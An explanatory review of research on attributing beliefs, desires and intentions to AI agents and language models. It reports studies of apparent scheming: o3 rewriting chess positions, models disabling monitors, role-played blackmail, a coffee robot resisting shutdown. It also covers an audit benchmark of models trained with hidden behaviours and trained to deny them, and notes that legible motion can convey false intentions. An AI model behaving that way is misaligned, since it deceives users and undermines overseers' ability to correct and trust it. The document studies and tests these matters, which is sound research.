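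Decision theorists can infer a person's beliefs and desires from their choices alone if the choices are coherent enough. For example, someone who prefers writing poems to fixing code, and fixing code to summarising emails, should also prefer writing poems to summarising emails. Coherence across only three tasks is weak evidence of desires, because a model that chooses at random between each pair will produce a consistent ranking three times out of four. With ten tasks, this would happen only about once in ten million attempts, so a consistent ranking is much stronger evidence.

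Even then, the model might just be choosing the task with the shortest description. To check, researchers would have to reword and reorder the tasks and see whether the model's choices stay the same. They could also make the preferred task harder to reach and see whether the model still chooses it.

### Scheming models and signing apes

People who say that a language model is scheming attribute quite elaborate desires to it, because they mean that it covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

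Sarah, the chimpanzee who chose the photographs for Premack and Woodruff, was one of these apes. She learned to communicate with tokens. Another chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such stories without working out how often an ape would produce a sensible combination by chance.

The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky. When he reviewed recordings of Nim's lessons, he found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs repeatedly requesting an orange. Terrace suggested that apes might just make signs for things they liked until somebody gave them a treat.

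Summerfield and colleagues think that much of the research on scheming has similar weaknesses. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but it may show only that models follow instructions. In another, researchers counted how often models cheated at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as cheating because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might simply have been playing badly.

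They are also suspicious of experiments with frightening cover stories. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, then learns that another is better. If it sometimes recommends one and sometimes the other, nobody will worry. They argue that many experiments have the same structure, but tell the model to complete a task at all costs and also to shut itself down. When the model wavers, people read this as a desire to survive.

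A model can do harm even if it is only playing a part. If a model with access to a company's email plays a blackmailer, its victim still gets blackmailed. The role-play explanation may, however, help us predict where else the model would do this. Summerfield and colleagues also give reasons to expect scheming, including that training often rewards something slightly different from what developers want, and that models learn from human writing, which describes many schemes.

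Better experiments could answer many of their objections. Suppose a model disables a monitoring program, and we suspect it did so because it believed the monitor would stop it from reaching its goal. We could run the same scenario but tell the model that the monitor only records the temperature of the building. If the model disables the monitor just as often, our explanation was wrong. We could also remove the instruction to succeed at all costs, to see how much the behaviour depended on it.

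### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

With most models, nobody knows for certain what desires an observer should find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AuditBench* by training behaviours into models and then testing whether an investigator could discover them. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and trying to make users emotionally attached. They combined two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which gave them 56 models.

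The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool gave the target model the openings of many different texts to continue, outside the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58%. Looking at activations also helped in some cases. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 attempts using conversation, and in 14 of 16 using a tool that describes activations in words.

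But tools that read or altered activations did not reliably help, and on the models trained more strongly not to confess, they did slightly more harm than good on average. Steering the models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

Some failures came from misinterpreting good evidence. One model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Transcripts contained direct descriptions of this pattern, but investigators mistook the motive for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Human investigators did better in an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective.

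The investigators had to identify behaviours, which is easier than establishing desires. A model that always flatters people may want them to like it, or may just have a habit of flattering. An investigator could test this by creating a case in which flattery would annoy the user and seeing whether the model stops. The researchers had also trained the models to show the hidden behaviours while playing a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, so an audit could succeed without revealing what the underlying model would do in another role.

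### A log of a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would record as many as possible of an AI system's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes over time. His proposed research programme comes close to what people want from these attributions, which is a way to follow an AI agent's decisions.

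Chalmers borrows a possible format from the philosopher David Lewis, in which each belief comes with a degree of confidence and each desire with a strength. For a language model that orders Jo's coffee, part of the log might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Time | Attitude | Content | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Believes | Ann is out | 0.9 |
| 10:02 | Desires | Jo has good coffee | 8 |
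| 10:03 | Believes | The shop is open | 0.7 |

A BDI agent can easily keep a log of its attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. For a language model, researchers would have to reconstruct the entries from its activations and behaviour. Chalmers suggests also logging the reasons for each attitude, which should help ordinary people, and the mechanisms behind it, which should help scientists.

Today's truth probes fall well short of a thought log. A researcher gives the probe a statement, such as "cakes bake at 450°F", and the probe estimates whether the model treats it as true. A thought log would have to find the statements itself, out of everything the model might be thinking about. It would also need to distinguish between kinds of attitude. When a model plays Darwin, the log should show that it is supposing rather than believing that there is an aether. Models may make this distinction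 internally, since Slocum and colleagues found that their stricter probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios.

Researchers would need to check even a complete log against the model's behavior, a point that *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* makes in its title. If the log contains the belief that the shop is open, they could change the corresponding activations to "closed" and run the model again. If the model still sends Jo's order to the shop, either it was not relying on that belief or it had another reason to send the order there that the log left out.

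## Do such attributions help people predict what an agent will do?

An accurate log of an agent's beliefs and desires may not help readers predict what the agent will do. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare people's predictions with and without the log. People can learn to predict AI systems, but the best evidence of this comes from practice with feedback. Very few experiments provide evidence on whether describing the agent's beliefs and desires improves predictions.

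### Feeling sure and being right

People may like an explanation, feel that they understand the agent, or predict its behaviour correctly, and any of these can happen without the others. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 70 people to receive either explanations of an agent's failures or no explanation. They planned to measure separately whether people could recognise the cause of a failure, how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the agent, and how much mental effort they needed.

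Much of the evidence on goals concerns only preferences. Gyevnar and colleagues measured how much people liked explanations of a car's driving. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people chose the explanations that best helped them understand an agent, and they preferred explanations of its strategy to explanations of a single action. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), people rated how useful they found explanations of a robot's unexpected actions. Stating the robot's goal scored 1.59 on average, hardly more than restating the action (1.53), while giving the relevant circumstances and a further action scored 4.06. These judgments don't show whether people could predict the agent better afterwards.

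Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer, and an altered version of the question, and asked them to guess GPT-4's answer to the altered version. People guessed first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, where random guessing would give 50%. The gain in accuracy amounts to around 15 more correct guesses in 700, which could easily be luck.

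The participants' notes suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation was useful when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, GPT-4 had mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and one participant used this to work out its answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations didn't cover the condition that had changed. Some misled people with a detail that sounded relevant. One participant had read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

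### Learning to predict Vicki

An earlier experiment shows that people can do much better with practice. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) argued that people who work with AI need a theory of its mind, including its strengths, beliefs and quirks. They tested this with Vicki, a model that answers questions about photographs by choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 answers.

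People either predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly or picked from the list the exact answer they thought it would give. Newcomers expected Vicki to be right about 75% of the time, but it was right only about 62% of the time. They were especially optimistic about counting, which such models did badly.

In the main experiment, each person saw the same question with 100 different photographs. After each of the first 50 guesses, some people found out what Vicki had done. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which were the test.

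| Who or what made the prediction | Will Vicki be right? | What will Vicki answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A simple rule | 58% (always "right") | 31% (Vicki's usual answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| People with feedback | 76% | 51% |

Part of the improvement in the last column came from learning which answers Vicki gave most often. Someone who learned only that would have scored 31%, so people must also have noticed which kinds of photograph went with which answers.

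Other participants got the same feedback along with one of three displays of Vicki's internal workings. One display showed how confident Vicki was in its five most likely answers, and the other two highlighted the parts of the photograph that had influenced it. None of the displays significantly improved people's predictions, and some groups did slightly worse with them. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they easily saw patterns in the displays that weren't there. With only 14 people for each combination of task and display, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The displays were also all mechanistic, so the experiment didn't test explanations in terms of beliefs and desires.

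A human-like reading of Vicki can also work in familiar settings and fail in a new one. Suppose we ask Vicki what colour the grass is in a photograph of a lawn. We might assume that it looks at the grass, forms a belief about its colour, and wants to report it. We would predict "green", and would usually be right.

Now suppose the photograph contains no grass. A person who wanted to answer truthfully would point this out, so we would predict that Vicki will too. But Vicki can't, because its training included only questions that fitted the picture. It tends to name one of the dominant colours instead, and for one set of photographs it answered "blue" every time.

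We could try to keep our interpretation by attributing to Vicki the false belief that the photograph shows blue grass. We might check by asking whether there is any grass. Vicki would probably answer "yes", but only because it says "yes" to most yes/no questions. Its answer would make us more confident in our explanation without supporting it. The rule that Vicki names a prominent colour predicts its answers better and doesn't mention beliefs or desires. People can learn such rules from 50 examples with feedback.

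### Agents that pursue goals

Vicki answers one question at a time. Attributing desires and intentions should help more with an agent that pursues something over many steps.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested how well 124 people understood an agent that had learned to play a simple strategy game. One group saw maps of what the agent was attending to, another saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the control group.

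This result fits the idea that people need to know both what an agent has noticed and what it expects to gain. But neither display described a belief or a desire in words, and the result doesn't show that the two displays together were significantly better than either one alone.

Showing people what would change an agent's action may also help them predict what it will do. In *RACCER* (2023), people saw how a situation would have to differ for an agent in a grid world to take another action, such as chopping or shooting. They then predicted the agent's actions in ten new situations, this time without explanations, and were right 76% of the time. They could have made these predictions by learning when the agent shoots, without learning what it wants.

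If an explanation states what the agent will do next, people can pass a prediction test by repeating it. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests also asking people what the agent is trying to achieve. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), researchers train separate agents on different goals and ask people to identify each agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. The researchers can then check each answer against the intended goal, as long as the agent's rewards actually led it to pursue that goal.

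The choice of comparison group can also make results hard to interpret. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a study in which experts predict a game agent's plan, such as building a barracks and then more workers. One group gets diagrams of what causes what in the game, while the other can instead look back at earlier states. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the diagrams or from the access to earlier states.

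In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), participants make eight predictions about an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Two features of this test are worth copying. First, four of the predictions resemble cases from the participants' training, while the other four require them to combine what they learned from different cases. Second, participants get two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know", and none for a mistake, which discourages guessing when they don't understand.

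None of these studies isolates the effect of describing an agent's beliefs and desires. To do that in the Overcooked kitchen, researchers could tell one group that the agent wants to serve soup and thinks the pot has room. A second group would get an equally long description of how the network calculates its actions, and a third would only watch the agent. Everyone would then predict what the agent does in new episodes, including some in which the pot is full but the agent has not registered it. If the first group did best only in those episodes, that would be good evidence that describing the agent's belief had helped.

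### What one answer suggests about the next

People who use language models must constantly judge what a model can do from what they have seen it do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 examples of such judgments. In each, a person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

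For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. According to that model, people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). An AI that fails an easy question seems unlikely to answer a hard one correctly, but people can infer little from a right answer to the easy question.

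These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they can fail with a language model. One question described how three people on a football team swapped positions and asked where Claire ended up. Llama-2 70B answered correctly. People who saw this became more confident that a model would also correctly answer a nearly identical question about Alice, which Llama-2 got wrong.

A model that can answer more questions may therefore serve people less well. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Students normally learn single-variable calculus first, so a user might trust the second model with all of mathematics and get more wrong answers from it than from the first.

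To measure how well people's expectations matched real models, the researchers scored each expectation as

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the probability a person gives that the model's answer is correct, y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and α sets how much foreseeing a wrong answer matters. With α = 1, the score suits someone who relies on a model whenever they are at least 50% sure its answer is correct, and with α = 99, someone who has to be 99% sure.

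GPT-4 did best of eight models at the 50% level, scoring 0.569 after the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. At the 99% level it did worst, with 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca did best, with 0.392. That difference is small, and the researchers estimated people's expectations using their model of human judgement. The language models are also long out of date. Developers could repeat the test with current models, but better average scores on ordinary benchmarks would not show how those models would do on it.

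### Explanations and altered questions

Researchers often test explanations by counterfactual simulation, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines as predicting what a model will do with a changed input after seeing the original input, output and explanation. Hong and Roth had people make these predictions, but most larger studies use language models.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted each decision for a similar case in which one or two details differed. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

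(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

Some explanations were worse than none, and between 5% and 15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, and gave as its reason the principle of not actively intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An observer who attributed to it a desire not to intervene would have predicted the first choice correctly but not the second.

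Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The score fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models). They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the small drop also means that another model's explanation provided most of the benefit, which is encouraging for anyone who has to explain an agent from the outside.

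The benefit depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped with predicting summaries of news articles, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended requests, the cases where people most need an explanation. The models' ordinary explanations didn't help any of five predictors. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often made confident, detailed and wrong claims about what would change the models' behaviour.

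We can't assume that explanations help people as much as they help language models. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved language models' accuracy by about 15 to 31 percentage points on average, but people's by only 2 points. A language model's guesses matched people's only about 60% of the time on yes/no questions, where random guesses would match about half the time.

### Predicting decisions from a single belief

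The explanations in these studies could mention anything. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) focuses on beliefs and tests whether one number, representing how strongly a model believes something, is enough to predict its decisions.

The researchers used three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced a higher result. They asked every model 16 questions about each of 500 cases of each kind. Some questions were about how likely something was. Others called for a decision under a given rule, such as recommending a test if the probability of disease is above a third. The researchers inferred the strength of the model's belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

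For decisions of this kind, their formula is

log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of the belief − log-odds of the threshold)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and a and b are constants that describe the model. As an invented example, suppose that a is 0, b is 3, and a model acts as if a patient has a 60% chance of disease, which is odds of 1.5. A threshold of one third has odds of 0.5, so the belief's odds are three times as high. Because b is 3, the odds that the model recommends a test are 3³, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. If we raise the threshold to 75%, the belief's odds are half the threshold's, and the probability falls to 11%.

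The predictions worked well for the most capable models, putting pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time. They were still accurate when the decision was posed in a way the researchers had left out when fitting the formula, such as a bet, and when it was about a subject they had left out, such as Werewolf. Less capable models were much harder to predict, especially in these new settings.

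This is the closest anyone has come to showing that attributing a belief helps to predict what an agent will do in new situations. The probabilities that capable models stated were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief, so a user could try asking a model how likely a disease is and then working out which tests it would recommend. But models changed their estimates as they reasoned, so a model may not act on the estimate it gives at the start of a task.

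The experiment tested only half of the proposal, because the instructions specified the models' goals and nobody had to infer their desires. A statistical program made the predictions, and people might use the same information less effectively. The results are also consistent with Bellot and colleagues' proofs about what an observer can guarantee when the environment changes.

### Agents that plan for an observer

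Agents can also make themselves easier to predict. To do this, an agent needs a model of what the people watching it expect. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish three aims:

- Explicable behaviour is what the observer would expect from an agent with a known goal.
- Predictable behaviour leaves the observer in little doubt about what the agent will do next to reach a known goal.
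- Legible behaviour shows the observer which goal the agent is pursuing.

An agent's actions can be predictable without looking sensible. Suppose a robot takes the long way round because its arm might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm will find the route odd, but may be able to predict the rest of it after the first step. Efficiency can also make an agent harder to predict. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), some robots chose their first moves to make the rest of their plan obvious. People who had seen a robot deal with two targets preferred these robots to the most efficient one. One participant said the efficient robot reminded them of "a dysfunctional computer".

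A legible agent applies Bayesian theory of mind to itself. It works out what an observer would infer from each possible action, then favours actions that point to its real goal. Suppose a robot wants an apple that is lying next to a pear. If it would drive straight ahead at first whichever fruit it wanted, an observer learns nothing about its goal from that move. But suppose it has a 30% chance of curving to the apple's side if it wants the apple and a 5% chance if it wants the pear. If an observer who thought both goals equally likely sees it curve that way, they should then be about 86% sure (0.3 / 0.35) that it wants the apple.

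This calculation goes wrong if the observer can't see what the robot sees. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2022), in *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry*, describe an observer who can see the apple but not the pear. If the robot swings wide to show that it doesn't want the pear, it will look as though it is ignoring the apple, so it should drive straight to the apple. Their robot therefore keeps track of what the observer can see and what the observer thinks the robot believes. It changes its route only if the gain in clarity is worth the extra time.

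Twelve students watched simulated robots and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which fruit a robot wanted. When they could see only the pear, the ordinary route led all of them to a wrong answer within two seconds. Both kinds of legible motion reduced such mistakes, but only the robot that allowed for the students' limited view also helped them answer faster. The other legible robot took a detour that slowed them down when they could see only the apple. Yet the students rated the two legible robots about equally easy to predict, so the ratings did not reflect the difference in response speed.

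To behave as users expect, language models would need a similar model of those expectations, and they don't yet have a good one. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), the best of six models anticipated only about 40% of what users expected from a response, even though users typically had about three expectations and the model could make many more guesses than that. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) found that people expect different answers from an AI than from another person, but the models' assumptions about users matched what people expect from each other. For example, the models tended to assume that users wanted validation.

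An agent that can work out which actions reveal its goal can also work out which ones hide it. Fukuchi and colleagues point out that the same method could lead an observer to infer a false intention.

### When people misread what an agent did

An agent can also learn to mislead people without calculating what they will infer. In one simulation, people watched videos of a robot hand and gave positive feedback when it seemed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, so the feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour.

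Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback in the light of what the evaluator believed. They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. The value of the behaviour is then

Σ (strength of each feature) × (how much the evaluator values it)

The evaluator's feedback follows the same formula, except that it uses the strength the evaluator *believes* each feature to have.

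Suppose an evaluator values a grasped ball at 10 and a hand close to the ball at 1. If the robot's hand is close but empty, its behaviour is worth 1, but an evaluator who thinks the robot is holding the ball will give it 11. Developers who treat 11 as the value of what the robot actually did will teach it to hover in front of the ball. If they know what the evaluator believed, they can conclude that being close and grasping are together worth 11.

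The developers still can't tell how to divide the 11 points between the two features. A second video from the side might help. If the evaluator sees that the hand is close but empty and gives it 1 point, the developers can work out that grasping is worth 10. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

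In practice, nobody has a full list of the features that a human evaluator uses to judge an agent. Lang and Forré show that developers could use a richer set of features instead, as long as a linear formula translates it into the evaluator's features in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest taking this richer set from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they have not tried this with real evaluators.

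## Can such attributions be used to check behaviour against ethical constraints?

Such attributions can help when a constraint depends on what an agent believed or intended, provided the attributions are right. If a program stores its beliefs and intentions, a computer can sometimes prove that the program will never knowingly choose a forbidden action. The evidence for opaque agents is much weaker, and the main study is about human drivers.

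Many constraints, such as speed limits, can be checked without any theory of mind, but some can't be stated without mentioning mental states. Suppose a chatbot tells Jo that the coffee shop is open when it is closed. The chatbot made a mistake if it believed the shop was open, but it lied if it believed the shop was closed and wanted to mislead Jo. The transcript is the same in both cases. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, note that the traditional definition of lying includes an intention to deceive, but that researchers studying lies by language models have left intention out because nobody had defined it clearly for such systems.

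### An accident, a side effect or a goal

Suppose a self-driving car goes through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The car had not detected the pedestrian, so the soaking was an accident.
- The car expected to soak the pedestrian but kept going because it was late, so the soaking was a known side effect.
- The car drove through the puddle in order to soak the pedestrian, so the soaking was its goal.

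The pedestrian gets equally wet in all three cases, but engineers would have to fix the car's perception in the first and its priorities in the second. In the third, they would want to find out how the car acquired such a goal, and would probably take it off the road in the meantime.

Lawyers draw similar distinctions. Direct intent covers only outcomes that the person wanted, while indirect intent also covers the almost certain side effects of what they wanted. Ordinary moral judgements also depend on this difference. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, people who had to choose which of two acts was worse judged a harm less wrong as a by-product than as a means to an end, for every violation tested, from theft to pollution. When people rated each act separately, the difference appeared for only about half of the violations.

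Intent matters more for some kinds of wrong than for others. In *When ignorance is no excuse*, Young and Saxe (2011) had 241 people each read one story and rate how morally wrong the act in it was, from 1 to 7. The person in the story acted either knowingly or unknowingly. The stories were about harming someone (for example, by serving peanuts to a cousin with an allergy), incest, and consuming something taboo, such as dog meat.

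| Act | Done knowingly | Done by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 6.68 | 2.05 |
| Incest | 6.03 | 4.24 |
| Taboo food or drink | 6.29 | 5.28 |

Ignorance lowered the rating by 4.6 points for harm but only by 1 point for taboo food or drink. Guilty intentions also mattered more for harm, since people judged a failed attempt to harm someone worse than a failed attempt at incest.

Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, found the same pattern for harm and incest with 400 new participants. FORRT's entry on *When ignorance is no excuse*, in an online atlas of replications, lists another successful replication, which covered most of the original experiments. The explanation for the pattern is less certain, because Sweetman and Newman used only one story about harm and one about incest, and they point out that stories about incest also tend to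 be stranger. The strangeness may have distracted readers from giving the person's ignorance as much weight as they usually would.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues cite Young and Saxe's study to support the claim that moral norms affect which intentions people commit to. But the study is about how observers judge an act, given what the person knew. It supports a different part of their case, which is that someone checking for harm needs to know about intentions. It also suggests that this is less important for some other rules. Patients might object to a hospital's AI system leaking their records almost as much if the leak was an accident. (These participants were judging people, so we can't assume they would judge machines in the same way.)

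Checkers also need to decide whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment, because, as *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026) describes, people rely on mental states to a different degree for each. According to earlier work by Fiery Cushman, how wrong an act seems depends largely on what the person believed and intended, while how much punishment it deserves also depends on what happened. The soaked pedestrian may therefore be owed a new coat even if the car did nothing wrong.

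### A test for goals

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) offer a way to tell a goal from a side effect in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward and colleagues build on this. In their simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

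We can apply this to two cars with invented preferences. The first, which is in a hurry, values arriving on time at 10 and soaking a pedestrian at −2. The second, which is malicious, values soaking a pedestrian at 5 and doesn't care when it arrives. Each can drive through a puddle or slow down, which would keep the pedestrian dry but make the car late.

| What happens | Value to the hurried car | Value to the malicious car |
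|---|---|---|
| It drives through the puddle | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 |
| It slows down | 0 | 0 |
| It slows down but arrives on time anyway | 10 | 0 |
| It slows down but the pedestrian gets soaked anyway | −2 | 5 |

If the hurried car could slow down and still be on time, it would prefer to slow down (10 against 8), so it intended to arrive on time. If the pedestrian were going to get soaked anyway, the hurried car would still drive through the puddle (8 against −2), so the soaking was a side effect. If someone else soaked the pedestrian, the malicious car would have no reason to drive through the puddle, so the soaking was its goal.

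The simple version of the test fails when an agent has two reasons that are each sufficient. Suppose a third car values punctuality and soaking people at 3 each, so driving through the puddle is worth 6. Guaranteeing either outcome alone makes slowing down worth only 3, so by this test the car intended neither, although it wanted both. Both research teams solve this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that would make another action just as good. That set contains both outcomes for the third car, but only punctuality for the hurried car, because punctuality is enough by itself.

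An agent can intend an outcome without valuing it for its own sake. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and resists being switched off before it has finished. If something else guaranteed that nobody would switch it off, the robot wouldn't need to resist, so the test counts resisting as intended. A safety check needs this result, because the robot is resisting shutdown even if it does so only to fetch coffee.

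However, the answer can depend on how we describe the outcomes. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man whose body will stop it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if we treat hitting the man and his death as separate outcomes, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If we treat them as one outcome, the person intends his death. They suggest using the second description when the person can't imagine the man surviving. A manufacturer could choose whichever description made its car look better.

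The test also classes accidents with known side effects, since neither is intended. To separate them, we have to know whether the agent expected the outcome, so we need its beliefs as well as its desires. Even an accident may deserve blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure this by comparing the action with an alternative:

blame = (reduction in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

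N sets how much cost counts as an excuse, with a larger N making it count for less. If driving on has a 90% chance of soaking someone, slowing down has a 10% chance and costs 2 more, and N is 10, the degree of blame is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. (With several alternatives, one uses whichever gives the most blame.)

The probabilities need not be the agent's own. In one of their examples, a doctor honestly believes that a drug is safe because he didn't bother to read the warnings. They would judge him by what he would have believed if he had read them. By the same reasoning, a car that fails to detect pedestrians because its manufacturer left out a standard sensor shouldn't be judged leniently for that failure.

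All this assumes that we know the agent's preferences. For cases where we don't, Ward and colleagues also give a definition based on behaviour. We could put a sprinkler next to the puddle so that the pedestrian gets soaked whatever the car does. If the car then slows down, soaking the pedestrian was probably its goal.

But a car that drives on may still have meant to splash the pedestrian. It may not have noticed the sprinkler, or it may have learned to drive at puddles near pedestrians and never learned to stop when this became pointless. A malicious car with such a rigid habit would pass the test. The behavioural definition agrees with the one based on preferences only if the agent adapts as well as possible to such changes, and adapts only when it gains by doing so.

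### Proving what a BDI agent will choose

A BDI agent's program stores its beliefs and intentions, so nobody has to infer them. This allows a much stronger check called model checking, in which a computer explores everything the program could do and looks for a violation.

Suppose the coffee robot may use Ann's staff card only with her permission. We could state the rule like this:

□(B(the card is Ann's) ∧ ¬B(Ann has agreed) → ¬I(use the card))

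The symbol □ means "always", B means "the robot believes", I means "the robot intends", and ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "if … then". The formula means that whenever the robot believes that the card is Ann's and does not believe that she has agreed, it does not intend to use the card.

The model checker runs the robot's program with every combination of information the robot could receive. If the robot learns three yes-or-no facts in each cycle (whose card it is, whether Ann has agreed, and whether the shop is open), there are 8 combinations per cycle and 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences over four cycles. Ordinary testing would cover only some of these. The checker can also stop following a run when it reaches a state it has already examined, so it can cover runs of any length if the number of possible states is finite and not too large.

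If the robot can break the rule, the checker produces a sequence of events in which it does. For example, the robot might believe that the card is its own and form the intention to use it, then discover that the card is Ann's. If its designers did not make it reconsider its intentions after such a discovery, it will still use the card and break the rule. Designers can easily miss this mistake because keeping to one's intentions is usually an advantage.

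Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied this approach to ethical decisions in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). Sometimes every available plan breaks some principle, as when an unmanned aircraft in an emergency has nowhere safe to land. They therefore gave their BDI agent an ethical policy that ranks violations by seriousness, and verified that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

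Paul Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Alan Winfield (2019) did something similar for a physical robot in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They built on a design from Winfield's *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018), in which a robot simulates each of its possible next actions and predicts the consequences for itself and others before acting. In one experiment, a humanoid robot was heading for its goal when a second robot, standing in for a human, moved towards danger. The first robot left its path to block the second, waited until it had stopped, and then went on to its goal. In some versions, the first robot could also call out "danger!" If the second replied that it had understood, the first reclassified it as responsible and didn't intervene. Bremner and colleagues used a BDI program to reason ethically about the simulated outcomes, and formally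 verified that reasoning.

These proofs are about choices, so they don't guarantee what happens in the world. If the coffee robot's camera misreads Ann's name on 2% of her cards, the robot may use those cards without permission and still satisfy the rule, because it never believes that they are Ann's. Its gripper might also pick up the wrong card. Winfield's robot can also simulate others wrongly, because it assumes that they keep moving in the same direction unless something is in their way. In one of five trials in which two such robots met head-on, each wrongly predicted that the other would go straight, and they turned into each other's path.

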